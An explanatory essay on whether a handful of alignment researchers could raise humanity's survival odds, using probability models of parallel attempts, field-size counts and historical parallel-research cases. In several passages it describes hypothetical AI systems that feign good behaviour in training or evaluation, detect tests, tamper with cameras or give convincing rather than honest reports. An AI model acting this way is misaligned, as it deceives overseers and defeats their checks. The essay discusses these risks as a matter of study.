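# Can a few alignment researchers change humanity's odds of survival? Parallel attempts, partial leads and research timelines

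## What it means for a few researchers to change the odds of survival

AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity at large, intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans, and the path to it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. If a superintelligence pursued goals that nobody intended, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Humanity's survival odds are the chance that AI does neither. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one, according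 to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

Suppose that ten capable people start work on alignment tomorrow. Does the probability that humanity survives go up, and if so, by how much?

On one view, ten alignment researchers could raise humanity's odds of survival by a worthwhile amount. Nobody knows which idea will lead to a solution, so each serious attempt that differs from the existing ones adds a chance of finding one, and only one attempt has to succeed. Once published, a solution is easy to copy. The field is small enough for ten people to open lines of work that nobody else is pursuing. Because everyone's life is at stake, even a tiny increase in the odds may matter more than anything else the ten could do with their careers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has written that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", a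 remark that appears in Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*.

The opposite answer is that a few researchers leave the odds practically unchanged. Ten people cannot do decades of work in a few years if each step has to wait for the one before. The companies building the most capable systems effectively set the deadline for a solution, and they are racing one another. If the ten find something, a company may judge it too slow or too expensive to use. If the field was ready for the finding, somebody else would have made it soon afterwards. AI professor Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that he thought safe, aligned AI was possible but that companies would not deliver it without regulation, which suggests that ten lobbyists might do more than ten theorists. Some optimists reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that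 he quit his AI safety job that same month because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, since he expects current methods to be enough.

Greenblatt's remark supports the case for ten extra researchers less than it seems to. He thinks a world that tries very hard, with international coordination and heavy spending on safety, could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. An effort on that scale could reduce the risk a lot even if ten extra people would barely change it. Garriga-Alonso's resignation is evidence of what one well-informed researcher believes, but Greenblatt and Hubinger are just as well informed, and both told Transformer's readers to expect the hard part when systems become much smarter than people.

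### Solved, solved in time, and solved because of these ten

People who give opposite answers are often answering different questions. Someone can be confident that alignment has a solution, and that a civilisation with a few centuries to spare would find it, without knowing whether anyone will find it before a superintelligence exists. Even if someone does find it in time, the ten newcomers may have made no difference, because others might have found it without them.

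Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that someone eventually solves alignment, a 30% chance that someone solves it before superintelligence, and a 30.1% chance of the latter if the ten researchers join in. An optimist who cites the 90% and a pessimist who cites the increase of a tenth of a percentage point could agree on every number and still each think the other was badly wrong.

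The tenth of a percentage point is the counterfactual impact of the ten researchers, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. People in the field usually meet this idea in the form used in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from the research organisation FAR.AI. The interviewer asked participants to imagine that catastrophe would have come "absent any effort from the AI safety community", but that the community prevented it, and then to say what the community had done. That thought experiment removes the whole community. The impact of only ten people is harder to estimate, because everyone else would still be at work without them, and others may pick up the same idea or take the same job.

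Researchers often contribute by getting a result sooner. Suppose ten researchers find a result two years before anyone else would have. If superintelligence arrives within those two years, their work may decide whether humanity survives. If it arrives ten years later, the world would have had the result anyway, and if it arrived the year before, the result is too late. How much the ten matter therefore depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives, which they can barely influence.

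### Measuring effort and small changes in risk

Effort is usually measured in person-years. One person-year is one person working full time for one year, so ten people working for five years and fifty people working for one year both supply fifty. This total leaves out serial time, which is the calendar time that work needs because each step depends on the one before, however many people are available. If a problem needs fifteen years of serial time, neither group can solve it in five. Forecasters disagree widely about how much serial time alignment needs, and this accounts for much of the dispute over the ten newcomers.

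People who discuss these questions measure the effect on risk in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so lowering the risk from 5% to 4.9999% averts one. In the invented example, the ten researchers raised the chance of a timely solution by a tenth of a percentage point, which is 1,000 in a million. Under the extreme assumptions that a timely solution always prevents catastrophe and the lack of one always brings it, they would have averted 1,000 microdooms, or 100 each. If humanity instead had a 60% chance of surviving without a timely solution and a 90% chance with one, the same research success would avert only three-tenths as many, or 300 for the group. There are several simple models for estimating how many microdooms a research career averts, and they differ mainly in assumptions like these.

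Probabilities near 0% or 100% are hard to compare by subtraction, so some writers convert them to odds or to log-odds. For a probability p of survival,

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 95% chance of survival means odds of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, or 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 2.94. To go back, divide the odds by the odds plus one: 19 / 20 = 0.95. Equal steps on the log-odds scale multiply the odds by equal factors, and a step of about 0.69 doubles them wherever one starts, which is why some people who think survival unlikely prefer the scale for judging actions.

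### How many people work on AI safety

How much difference ten people make to the field's size depends on how many already work in it. The usual source is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published that September. McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find and estimated the full-time equivalents at each. His total was about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The 70 technical organisations include the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15. Most of the technical researchers either do experimental work on present-day models or work on interpretability, which explains a system's behaviour from its internal computations.

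The figure of about 300 alignment researchers that circulated in 2023 comes from McAleese's 2022 count, *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers*, which put the field at 300 technical researchers and 100 others. The number of technical researchers seems to have doubled in three years, though some of the increase comes from a difference in counting, since his newer list also includes more people in earlier years than the old one did.

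Counts like these rest on a lot of judgement. McAleese found organisations using an AI research tool, then estimated their staff by going through their websites by hand. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, he noted 21 fellows in 2022 but settled on five, since many of them also worked elsewhere. In 2025 he entered 25. A member of the centre then told him that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of transformative AI, and McAleese agreed that he could lower the number. Apart Research appears twice in the technical table, once with ten people and once with 40, so the total of 620 active technical staff is probably too high by at least ten.

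The larger error is almost certainly an undercount. McAleese counted people at organisations that he recognised as working on AI safety. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university objected that this leaves out a great deal of academic work, including that of people who spend nearly all their time on safety but do not use the label, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes too. McAleese accepted the main point. Someone who splits their time between ordinary work on language models and new alignment methods does not appear in his figures. His total of 1,100 is best read as the staff of organisations known for AI safety. More people than that do useful safety research worldwide, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

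Ten newcomers would increase the field's 620 technical staff by 1.6%. But the field is already growing without them. The curve that McAleese fitted to his technical data rises by 21% a year, which at the present size means about 130 more people annually, or ten roughly every four weeks. If the ten resemble the people who were coming anyway, their arrival moves the field's growth forward by about a month.

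A few new researchers would make up a larger share of an area where few others work. Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, beliefs, concepts and agency are, meant to apply to any mind, and its practitioners regard it as the core of the alignment problem. McAleese's table lists eight people at active organisations in that category: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. Adding the four at the Alignment Research Center, which he files under theoretical safety research, gives twelve, or about 2% of the technical field. Another ten used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but McAleese marks its agent-foundations work as closed in 2024 and lists the institute again under advocacy, with five people. Theorists at universities are probably undercounted here, as they are elsewhere. Still, ten newcomers could nearly double the number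 of people on this kind of problem, and the argument that a handful of researchers matters is most plausible there. That argument also depends on the premise that the solution lies in agent foundations, which many researchers who experiment on current models would deny.

### How large experts think the risk is

Estimates of the danger vary widely, partly because they answer different questions. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The survey used three versions of the question, and each had a median of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. A newer survey, from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-related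 catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. That definition includes disasters from which humanity could recover, but excludes disempowerment without mass deaths. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid.

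Some individual estimates are higher. Hubinger's personal estimate, which is not Anthropic's, is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable for the same event, but that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which could include disasters that most people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer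 scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that the people listed don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects such estimates because scientific claims have to be open to disproof, as she told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

These numbers limit how much risk alignment researchers can avert, however many of them there are. If LeCun is right, the entire danger comes to fewer than 100 microdooms. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, Transformer reported. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so on his view all future alignment research can avert at most 50,000 to 80,000 microdooms of extinction risk. A higher estimate leaves more risk to avert,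 but research may not be able to avert it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Scripps News that he thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, and his institute has left agent foundations for advocacy.

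## How many independent attempts raise the chance that one succeeds

The case for ten more researchers usually rests on a short piece of probability. Suppose that each attempt at alignment has a chance p of producing a solution, and that the failure of one attempt makes the failure of another no more or less likely. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

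P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing a solution, nearly ten times the chance of one. A hundred attempts have a 63% chance. This falls short of 100% because sometimes several attempts succeed when one would have been enough. Ten more attempts therefore add less when many are already under way. They add 9.6 percentage points if there are no others, but 3.5 if there are already a hundred.

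Nobody knows what p is for alignment, and 1% is only a convenient number. If p were one in 100,000, a hundred attempts would have a 0.1% chance of producing at least one success. Crowding would hardly matter then, and ten more attempts would add 0.01 percentage points, which is still up to 100 microdooms.

### Attempts that share an assumption

Researchers rarely fail independently of one another. They read the same papers, use the same tools and take many of the same things for granted. Suppose that a hundred attempts all depend on one assumption, for instance that people can read a system's goals off its internal computations, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If it is false, every attempt fails. Any single attempt still has a 1% chance, because 20% of 5% is 1%. But the chance that at least one of the hundred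 succeeds is now

0.20 × (1 − 0.95^100) ≈ 20%

and no number of extra people can push it above 20%. With only ten attempts the shared assumption would have done little harm, lowering the chance from 9.6% to 8.0%. The damage from correlated failure grows with the size of the field.

Now keep the hundred attempts but divide them among several assumptions, each with its own independent 20% chance of being true.

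| Different assumptions | Attempts on each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% |
| 2 | 50 | 34% |
| 5 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 57% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |

Ten newcomers who join the hundred people working on a single assumption add about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success. If they start work on a second assumption instead, they add 6.4 points, more than a hundred times as much. Even if their assumption has only a 2% chance of being true, they add 0.6 points. So the number of different assumptions matters more than the number of people. Not every neglected assumption is worth pursuing, though, because sometimes everyone who looked at it found a good reason to think it false.

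*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), an economics paper on research, makes a similar distinction. It defines the variety of approaches in a market as the fraction of possible projects that at least one firm develops, and treats further firms on the same project as duplication. By that definition, the roughly 620 technical staff in McAleese's count are certainly fewer than 620 attempts. Forty people pursuing one method at one company are closer to a single attempt with a better chance of working.

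In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, the alignment theorist johnswentworth (2022) questioned a proposal to fund almost everyone who wants to try alignment research. The proposal borrows from venture capital. A few researchers produce most of the value and funders cannot pick them out in advance, so funders should place many uncorrelated bets. He thought newcomers' ideas were too similar for the bets to be uncorrelated. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. Newcomers with a taste for theory tend to reinvent methods by which a machine infers what people want from their behavior, and he had started there himself. His impression was that most people need about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful.

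To put his guess into the model, suppose 75 of a hundred newcomers share one assumption and the other 25 work independently, each with the same 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then 37%. The chance that at least one of the 25 succeeds is 22%, slightly more than the 20% chance for the 75.

Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that using AI to help align AI is not a bad idea at all, and that the newcomers' suggestions are more like entire research topics than single ideas for solving alignment. If so, 75 people could work on that topic and still try quite different things, so their attempts would be less correlated than they look. The 75% figure is one mentor's impression. The mentor also thought the problem could be partly fixed. He had spent a summer training about a dozen people, largely by making them attack their own plans, and he estimated from his own impression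 of the teaching that this saved the median participant about three years.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares methods more systematically, though it covers safeguards rather than researchers. Suppose that ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and that any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. Dung and Mai point out that all ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and once in ten times if they are perfectly correlated. They then examine which of seven general conditions might cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail.

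Dung and Mai concluded that the three cheap techniques were the most alike, sharing almost all their weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. A variant replaces the human raters with an AI, and in weak-to-strong generalisation a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. All three could fail if a system learns to feign good behaviour early in training, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail because a system behaves well in training and then generalises in a dangerous way. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive to use something else.

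Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument, not experiments. Two techniques with the same weakness also may not fail on the same occasion. But the weaknesses of the seven techniques overlap too much to use the simple formula, which assumes the techniques are independent.

Publication figures suggest that the field has also moved towards certain topics as it has grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from a combined 18% to 60%. The early percentages may be based on few papers, and the share for agent foundations could have fallen even if the number of people working on it stayed steady. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matches research agendas to core problems. It lists 24 agendas on the difficulty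 of specifying human values and six on corrigibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist correction or shutdown. These counts are rough, because reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but they suggest that ten newcomers could find important problems that few others are working on.

### How long the first success takes

Extra attempts can also bring a solution sooner. Suppose that each attempt succeeds at a constant rate h per year. With n independent attempts the combined rate is nh, the chance that none has succeeded after t years is e^(−nht), and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nh). If no attempt can succeed before a minimum period T has passed, however lucky it is, the expected wait becomes

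T + 1/(nh)

Take h = 1/500, so that a lone attempt would need 500 years on average.

| | No minimum period | Minimum of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts | 50 years | 70 years |
| 100 attempts | 5 years | 25 years |

If success requires no minimum period of work, going from 10 to 100 attempts cuts the expected wait by nine-tenths. With a minimum of 20 years, it still saves 45 years, but the wait never falls below 20, so no number of attempts would succeed in time if superintelligence arrives in 15 years. Nate Soares and others think that much alignment work has to happen in sequence, which would make the minimum period long. Attempts can also fail together. If they all depend on the same false assumption, none will ever succeed.

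These formulas help assess an argument that optimists made in 2022. They counted about 150 people working full time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade before, and said alignment looked stuck because hardly anyone had tried to solve it. Most scientific breakthroughs, they argued, come after thousands of people have worked on a problem for a long time, so a lack of progress from so few was to be expected. They also thought the researchers' own pessimism was not a good guide, since Wilbur Wright, two years before he helped achieve powered flight, thought it was fifty years away.

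Steady growth from five people to 150 over ten years comes to roughly 430 person-years. If each person-year had a 1 in 500 chance of producing a solution, the chance of having none by 2022 was still 43%. At a tenth of that rate, it was 92%. The optimists were therefore right that the lack of a solution in 2022 was weak evidence that alignment is hopeless.

The optimists' argument has weakened since. McAleese's counts, which are higher than theirs, imply that technical researchers put in about 1,300 further person-years between 2022 and 2025. At a rate of 1 in 500, the chance of still having no solution after all that work is about 3%. So either the rate is much lower, or the attempts shared false assumptions, or a solution takes a minimum amount of time that has not yet passed. More people would help a good deal if the rate is low, but much less in the other two cases.

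Sceptics in 2022 doubted that a larger field would explore more ideas. They argued that large groups of researchers tend to conform and that experienced people lose time to newcomers who do not yet understand the problem. One complained that almost every agenda in use was at least five years old. Optimists answered that ten thousand people could work in hundreds of separate organisations, each with its own habits, but that would help only if the organisations started from different ideas.

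### Keeping the best of many ideas

We have assumed so far that an attempt either solves alignment or achieves nothing. In practice, ideas vary in value, and the gain from having many of them depends on how that value is distributed. Suppose it follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as IQ scores do. The best of ten ideas then typically scores about 122 and the best of a hundred about 137, which is a small gain for ten times the work.

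Extra attempts help much more when the value of projects follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few values lie far above the rest. The Harvard economist Scherer (2011) used such a distribution in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, with half of all projects worth less than $1,000 and about one in 44 worth more than $100,000. The best of ten draws from it is typically worth about $32,000, and the best of a hundred about $290,000. The collections of real innovations that Scherer cites support this choice, since the most profitable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the profits.

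Scherer treated research as throwing darts at a board with a hundred cells, each hiding a payoff drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. On an average board, the largest payoff made up nearly half of the total. At $6,000 a throw, a firm that could see the payoffs and aim perfectly would hit the 22 cells worth more than that and stop. For a firm throwing blindly, the best average result over 40 boards came from 50 throws. That exact number is unreliable because heavy-tailed samples vary so much, but blind throwers often did better by making more throws than a firm with perfect aim would need. Of a hundred random throws, about 36 earned nothing because they hit a cell that an earlier throw had already hit. He adds that more throws would be wasted if an organisation's throws all tended towards the same part of the board.

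Heavy tails are a good reason to want many different alignment ideas if better ideas lead to better outcomes. But there may be a threshold below which no idea keeps a superintelligence safe and everyone dies. In that case, near misses are worth nothing unless somebody can build on them. People also have to recognize the best idea for the field to benefit from it.

### Recognising a solution

Suppose that each of a hundred attempts has a 1% chance of producing a real solution, and that researchers have a test that every real solution passes, along with 5% of failures. On average, one attempt will produce a real solution, and about five failures will also pass the test. More attempts would not improve this ratio, since a thousand would yield on average ten real solutions and about fifty false ones. Even if all hundred attempts fail, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes the test.

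The hundred attempts have a 63% chance of containing a real solution, but if people can use only one candidate and cannot tell apart the ones that passed the test, their chance of picking a real solution is 17%. Ten attempts would give an 8% chance, and a million would give the same 17% as a hundred. A better test would raise that limit. If the test passed only one failure in a thousand, the same hundred attempts would give a 61% chance. On these numbers, ten newcomers who improved the test would do far more good than ten who proposed further solutions.

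Researchers in other fields can often make do with a poor first test because a decisive one follows. In alignment, the decisive test would be to build a superintelligence by the proposed method and see what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a level of intelligence where misalignment would be lethal. If he is right, nobody can run this test on the candidates one by one and discard those that fail, so humanity would get only one pick.

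Researchers test their ideas on weaker systems, where they can do so without risking everyone's life. They worry that a method that works on weak systems will fail on strong ones. Several of the conditions that Dung and Mai list would undermine the test as well as the method. A system that feigns good behaviour in training may also feign it in an evaluation, and a system far more capable than its evaluators may produce work that they cannot judge. The rate of false passes could then be much higher than 5%. If half of the failed attempts passed the test, there would be about fifty false solutions for each true one.

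Tests can also reject good ideas. One reader of johnswentworth worried that alignment researchers drop an idea as soon as someone finds a way it might fail, when perhaps no idea is certain to work. johnswentworth replied that there will always be surprises with AGI, so a plan that breaks at the first one is bound to fail. He added that experience with similar cases often settles a question without a formal experiment. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He wrote that it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments and that the field often dismisses useful ideas for wrong reasons. If the field wrongly rejects half of its real solutions, the chance that a hundred attempts leave it with at least one falls from 63% to 39%. Applying the same test more leniently would save more good ideas but also let through more false solutions, so reducing one kind of error increases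 the other.

### Nelson and Scherer on running several paths at once

During the Cold War, economists began studying how to choose between untested approaches, as the US Air Force had to decide how many rival aircraft designs to pay for. Richard Nelson studied the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Scherer retells an example with invented numbers from Nelson's 1961 article.

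The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing it shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design, with a 40% chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With a single prototype the expected cost is

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is only 0.6² = 36%. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves more than that in later development, so the total falls to $88 million and the time to 51 months. A third prototype raises the cost again and saves another four months.

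Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out an option. The Air Force could build one prototype, test it, and build another only if the first proved poor.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
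| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building prototypes in turn is the cheapest plan and the slowest. Once delay costs $1 million a month, building three in parallel is the best plan. Scherer thought a fixed charge for delay was too crude and preferred to count the benefits people lose each year they go without the finished product. The larger those benefits, the more paths are worth pursuing at once.

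He also worked through a case in which each trial has a 1% chance of success and costs $1,000, and a success brings $25,000 a year until the 25th year. A firm that has to run all its trials in one year does best with 108, which gives it a 66% chance of success. If it can spread them over four years and stop at the first success, it should plan for as many as 264, which gives it a 93% chance of success. Most of the gain in profit came from allowing a second year, and extending the schedule further made little difference.

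Nelson and Scherer both described when it is worth paying for several paths at once. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, named three circumstances: the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. RAND's longer summary of the paper adds that the early stages must substantially reduce the uncertainty. Scherer found that the case for many paths grows with the value of success and the difficulty of each trial. It weakens if researchers can learn from one failure before starting the next attempt. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* treats this as a trade-off. Running tests at the same time gives results sooner but requires more tests, because no test can benefit from another's results.

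Alignment meets most of these conditions. The advance is large, experts disagree about which approach is best, and a small team costs far less than the data centres that train the most capable models. Success is so valuable that money should not limit the number of attempts, though a shortage of capable people and different ideas still does. Trying ideas one at a time is risky when nobody knows the deadline. If each attempt takes five years and superintelligence is ten years away, a team working this way can make only two attempts.

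Alignment research may not meet the condition that early work reduces the uncertainty. Nelson's prototypes were worth building because a test flight showed which design was good. If a few years of work on an alignment method cannot show whether it would work on a superintelligence, people who develop ten methods in parallel will have no good way to choose among them. William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom's 1969 article *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* gives three reasons for keeping several approaches going: better information for a decision, open options, and a hedge against a bad outcome. The last two still have some value when information is poor, for example if the favoured method visibly fails on a weaker system and another is ready to replace it.

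### The atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb programme is a famous case of parallel research. According to Scherer, the US authorities at first supported five ways of producing fissionable material, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. Three of the five enriched uranium, and the other two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. Four went into production. The programme also pursued two bomb designs to completion, a gun-type uranium bomb and an implosion-type plutonium bomb, and both worked.

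The planners could not have known early which methods would succeed. The ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries, but at the time it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942. A planner who had backed only one of the two favourites might easily have chosen the centrifuge.

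If four out of five is a fair guide to the routes' prospects, each had an 80% chance of working. Two independent routes would then give a 96% chance that at least one worked, and the others would mostly add speed and insurance. That is very different from a search in which each attempt has a 1% chance. The routes were not fully independent, because all of them would have been useless if an explosive chain reaction had been impossible. But physicists had good theoretical reasons to think it was possible, while alignment researchers have no theory of comparable strength. The simple formula also leaves out that the uranium methods could be combined, with one plant further enriching material that another had partly enriched. It would be good news for alignment if partial solutions could be combined in the same way.

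The bomb's makers could measure how much material each plant produced and how pure it was. In July 1945 they tested the implosion design in the New Mexico desert, and if the test had failed, they would have lost some plutonium and time. But one danger resembled the one in alignment. Some of the physicists had asked whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and they could not settle that by trial. They calculated that it would not happen, using physics they already trusted, and then went ahead.

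### The COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 the US government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six main candidates, two for each of three techniques: messenger RNA, a harmless virus that carries a gene into the body's cells, and purified protein. By the end of February 2021, US regulators had authorised three of the six: both messenger RNA vaccines and Janssen's virus-based one. Britain had authorised AstraZeneca's virus-based vaccine in December 2020. Novavax's protein vaccine reached Americans only in July 2022. Sanofi and GSK had to rework theirs after it produced a weak response in older volunteers.

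The programme's six vaccines used a variety of techniques, but all of them trained the immune system on the same target, the spike protein on the surface of the virus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each candidate had a 30% chance of success. Six independent candidates would have had an 88% chance of producing at least one vaccine. Now suppose there was a 60% chance that immunity to the spike protein protects people, and that each candidate had a 50% chance of success if it does. Each candidate's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance of at least one vaccine falls to 59%. The shared assumption turned out to be true, and several candidates succeeded. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had given the developers good reason to make that assumption. Most alignment methods also share assumptions, but there is much less evidence for those assumptions.

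Vaccine developers could also tell when they had succeeded. The main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine had about 43,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. Of the 170 COVID-19 cases counted, 162 were in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. That result took only months, and a failed vaccine would have left the volunteers about as exposed to the virus as before. Unlike a virus, an AI system more capable than its evaluators might detect that it is being tested and behave safely until the test is over.

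## How researchers choose and follow partial leads

Researchers often use what they learn from one idea to choose the next, whereas the formula for independent attempts treats each idea as separate. Some people informally call this way of working "pulling a thread". It means noticing an anomaly or a partial result, following it without knowing whether it leads to a solution, and using whatever turns up, even a failure, to choose the next lead.

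Astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be if it was pulling Uranus off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury strayed too, by a tiny amount, so Le Verrier proposed a second unseen planet, this one near the Sun. Observers looked for it for decades and found nothing. Their failure made it more likely that the fault lay in Newton's theory of gravity, and in 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

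### What a failure is worth

Suppose there are 20 possible approaches to alignment, in four families of five. Each family depends on a different assumption. Exactly one assumption is true, and exactly one approach in the family that depends on it works. A team needs a year to try an approach. At the start, each approach has a 5% chance of working.

If a team fails and discovers that the assumption behind its approach is false, it can also drop the other four approaches in that family. Each of the remaining 15 then has a 6.7% chance of working, which rises to 10% after a second assumption is found false and 20% after a third. If the attempts were independent, each remaining approach's chance would stay at 5% however many had failed.

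| What a team learns from a failed attempt | Average time to a solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it may try the same approach again | 20 years |
| That this approach does not work | 10.5 years |
| Whether the assumption behind it is false | 4.5 years |

Other teams benefit only if they hear about the failure. Four teams that share what they learn can start in four different families. After a year they know which assumption is true, and they can spend the second year trying the four approaches left in that family, so they always finish within two years. If the teams don't share their failures and each picks its leads at random, the chance that at least one of them finishes within two years is 48%.

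This example assumes that one of the approaches works. If there is an even chance that none does, ruling out three families makes each remaining approach more worth trying, because its chance of working rises from 2.5% to 4%. But the chance that any of them works falls from 50% to 20%.

Real failures are also harder to interpret. A team may not know whether its assumption was false or it just did the work badly, and researchers have little incentive to write up what went wrong.

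### Productive mistakes

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi thought that nearly all progress would come from ideas that turn out to be wrong. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) wrote that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but that the field was still making progress. He took the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for "making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimura and Taniyama formulated a conjecture that later gave Andrew Wiles a way to prove Fermat's last theorem. Shimi's other examples include Copernicus, whose sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than the old system.

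Shimi then went through alignment research he had doubts about and named what he had gained from each piece. One piece was the work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. He disagreed with its framing and with every proposed solution, but he thought it had pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain exactly why they couldn't.

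People in the field sometimes ask which alignment researcher they would most like to have ten copies of. Shimi thought this was the wrong question, because one person's way of looking at a problem yields less and less new evidence. He considered Einstein a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at noticing what known physics already implied. A funder who accepts this argument would spread money over people with different backgrounds and conceptual bets, even if some look weaker on paper.

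Shimi's historical examples are all mistakes that led to progress. Estimating how often that happens would also require counting the mistakes that didn't, and he expected most new ideas to be garbage. Time is a bigger difficulty. Copernicus published in 1543, and Newton didn't explain why the planets move as they do until 1687. Shimi was working to a deadline of 5 to 15 years, of which more than four have now passed. He admitted that fundamental science has usually taken much longer, but hoped people could learn to speed it up by studying what had held it back.

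Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace were more hopeful about timing, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum that one of the new researchers might be "just a year away" from the crucial insight. But if insights depend on earlier leads, a newcomer can be that close only when other people have already done most of the work. One reader also objected that the number of people in a field is a poor guide to its progress.

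### Building a proposal and then breaking it

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on alignment theory for about a decade, recommends an exercise called Builder/Breaker. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he advises newcomers to propose a way to make a safe and useful AGI and then look for the fundamental reason it cannot work.

For example, the builder might suggest rewarding an AI whenever a laboratory's cameras show that all is well. The breaker points out that a clever enough system could tamper with the cameras. The builder adds a rule that the system must report any tampering. The breaker replies that people can reward only the reports they believe, so the system may learn to be convincing instead of honest. They have now rediscovered much of the ELK problem, and they have reason to doubt any proposal in which people judge the system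 by what they can see.

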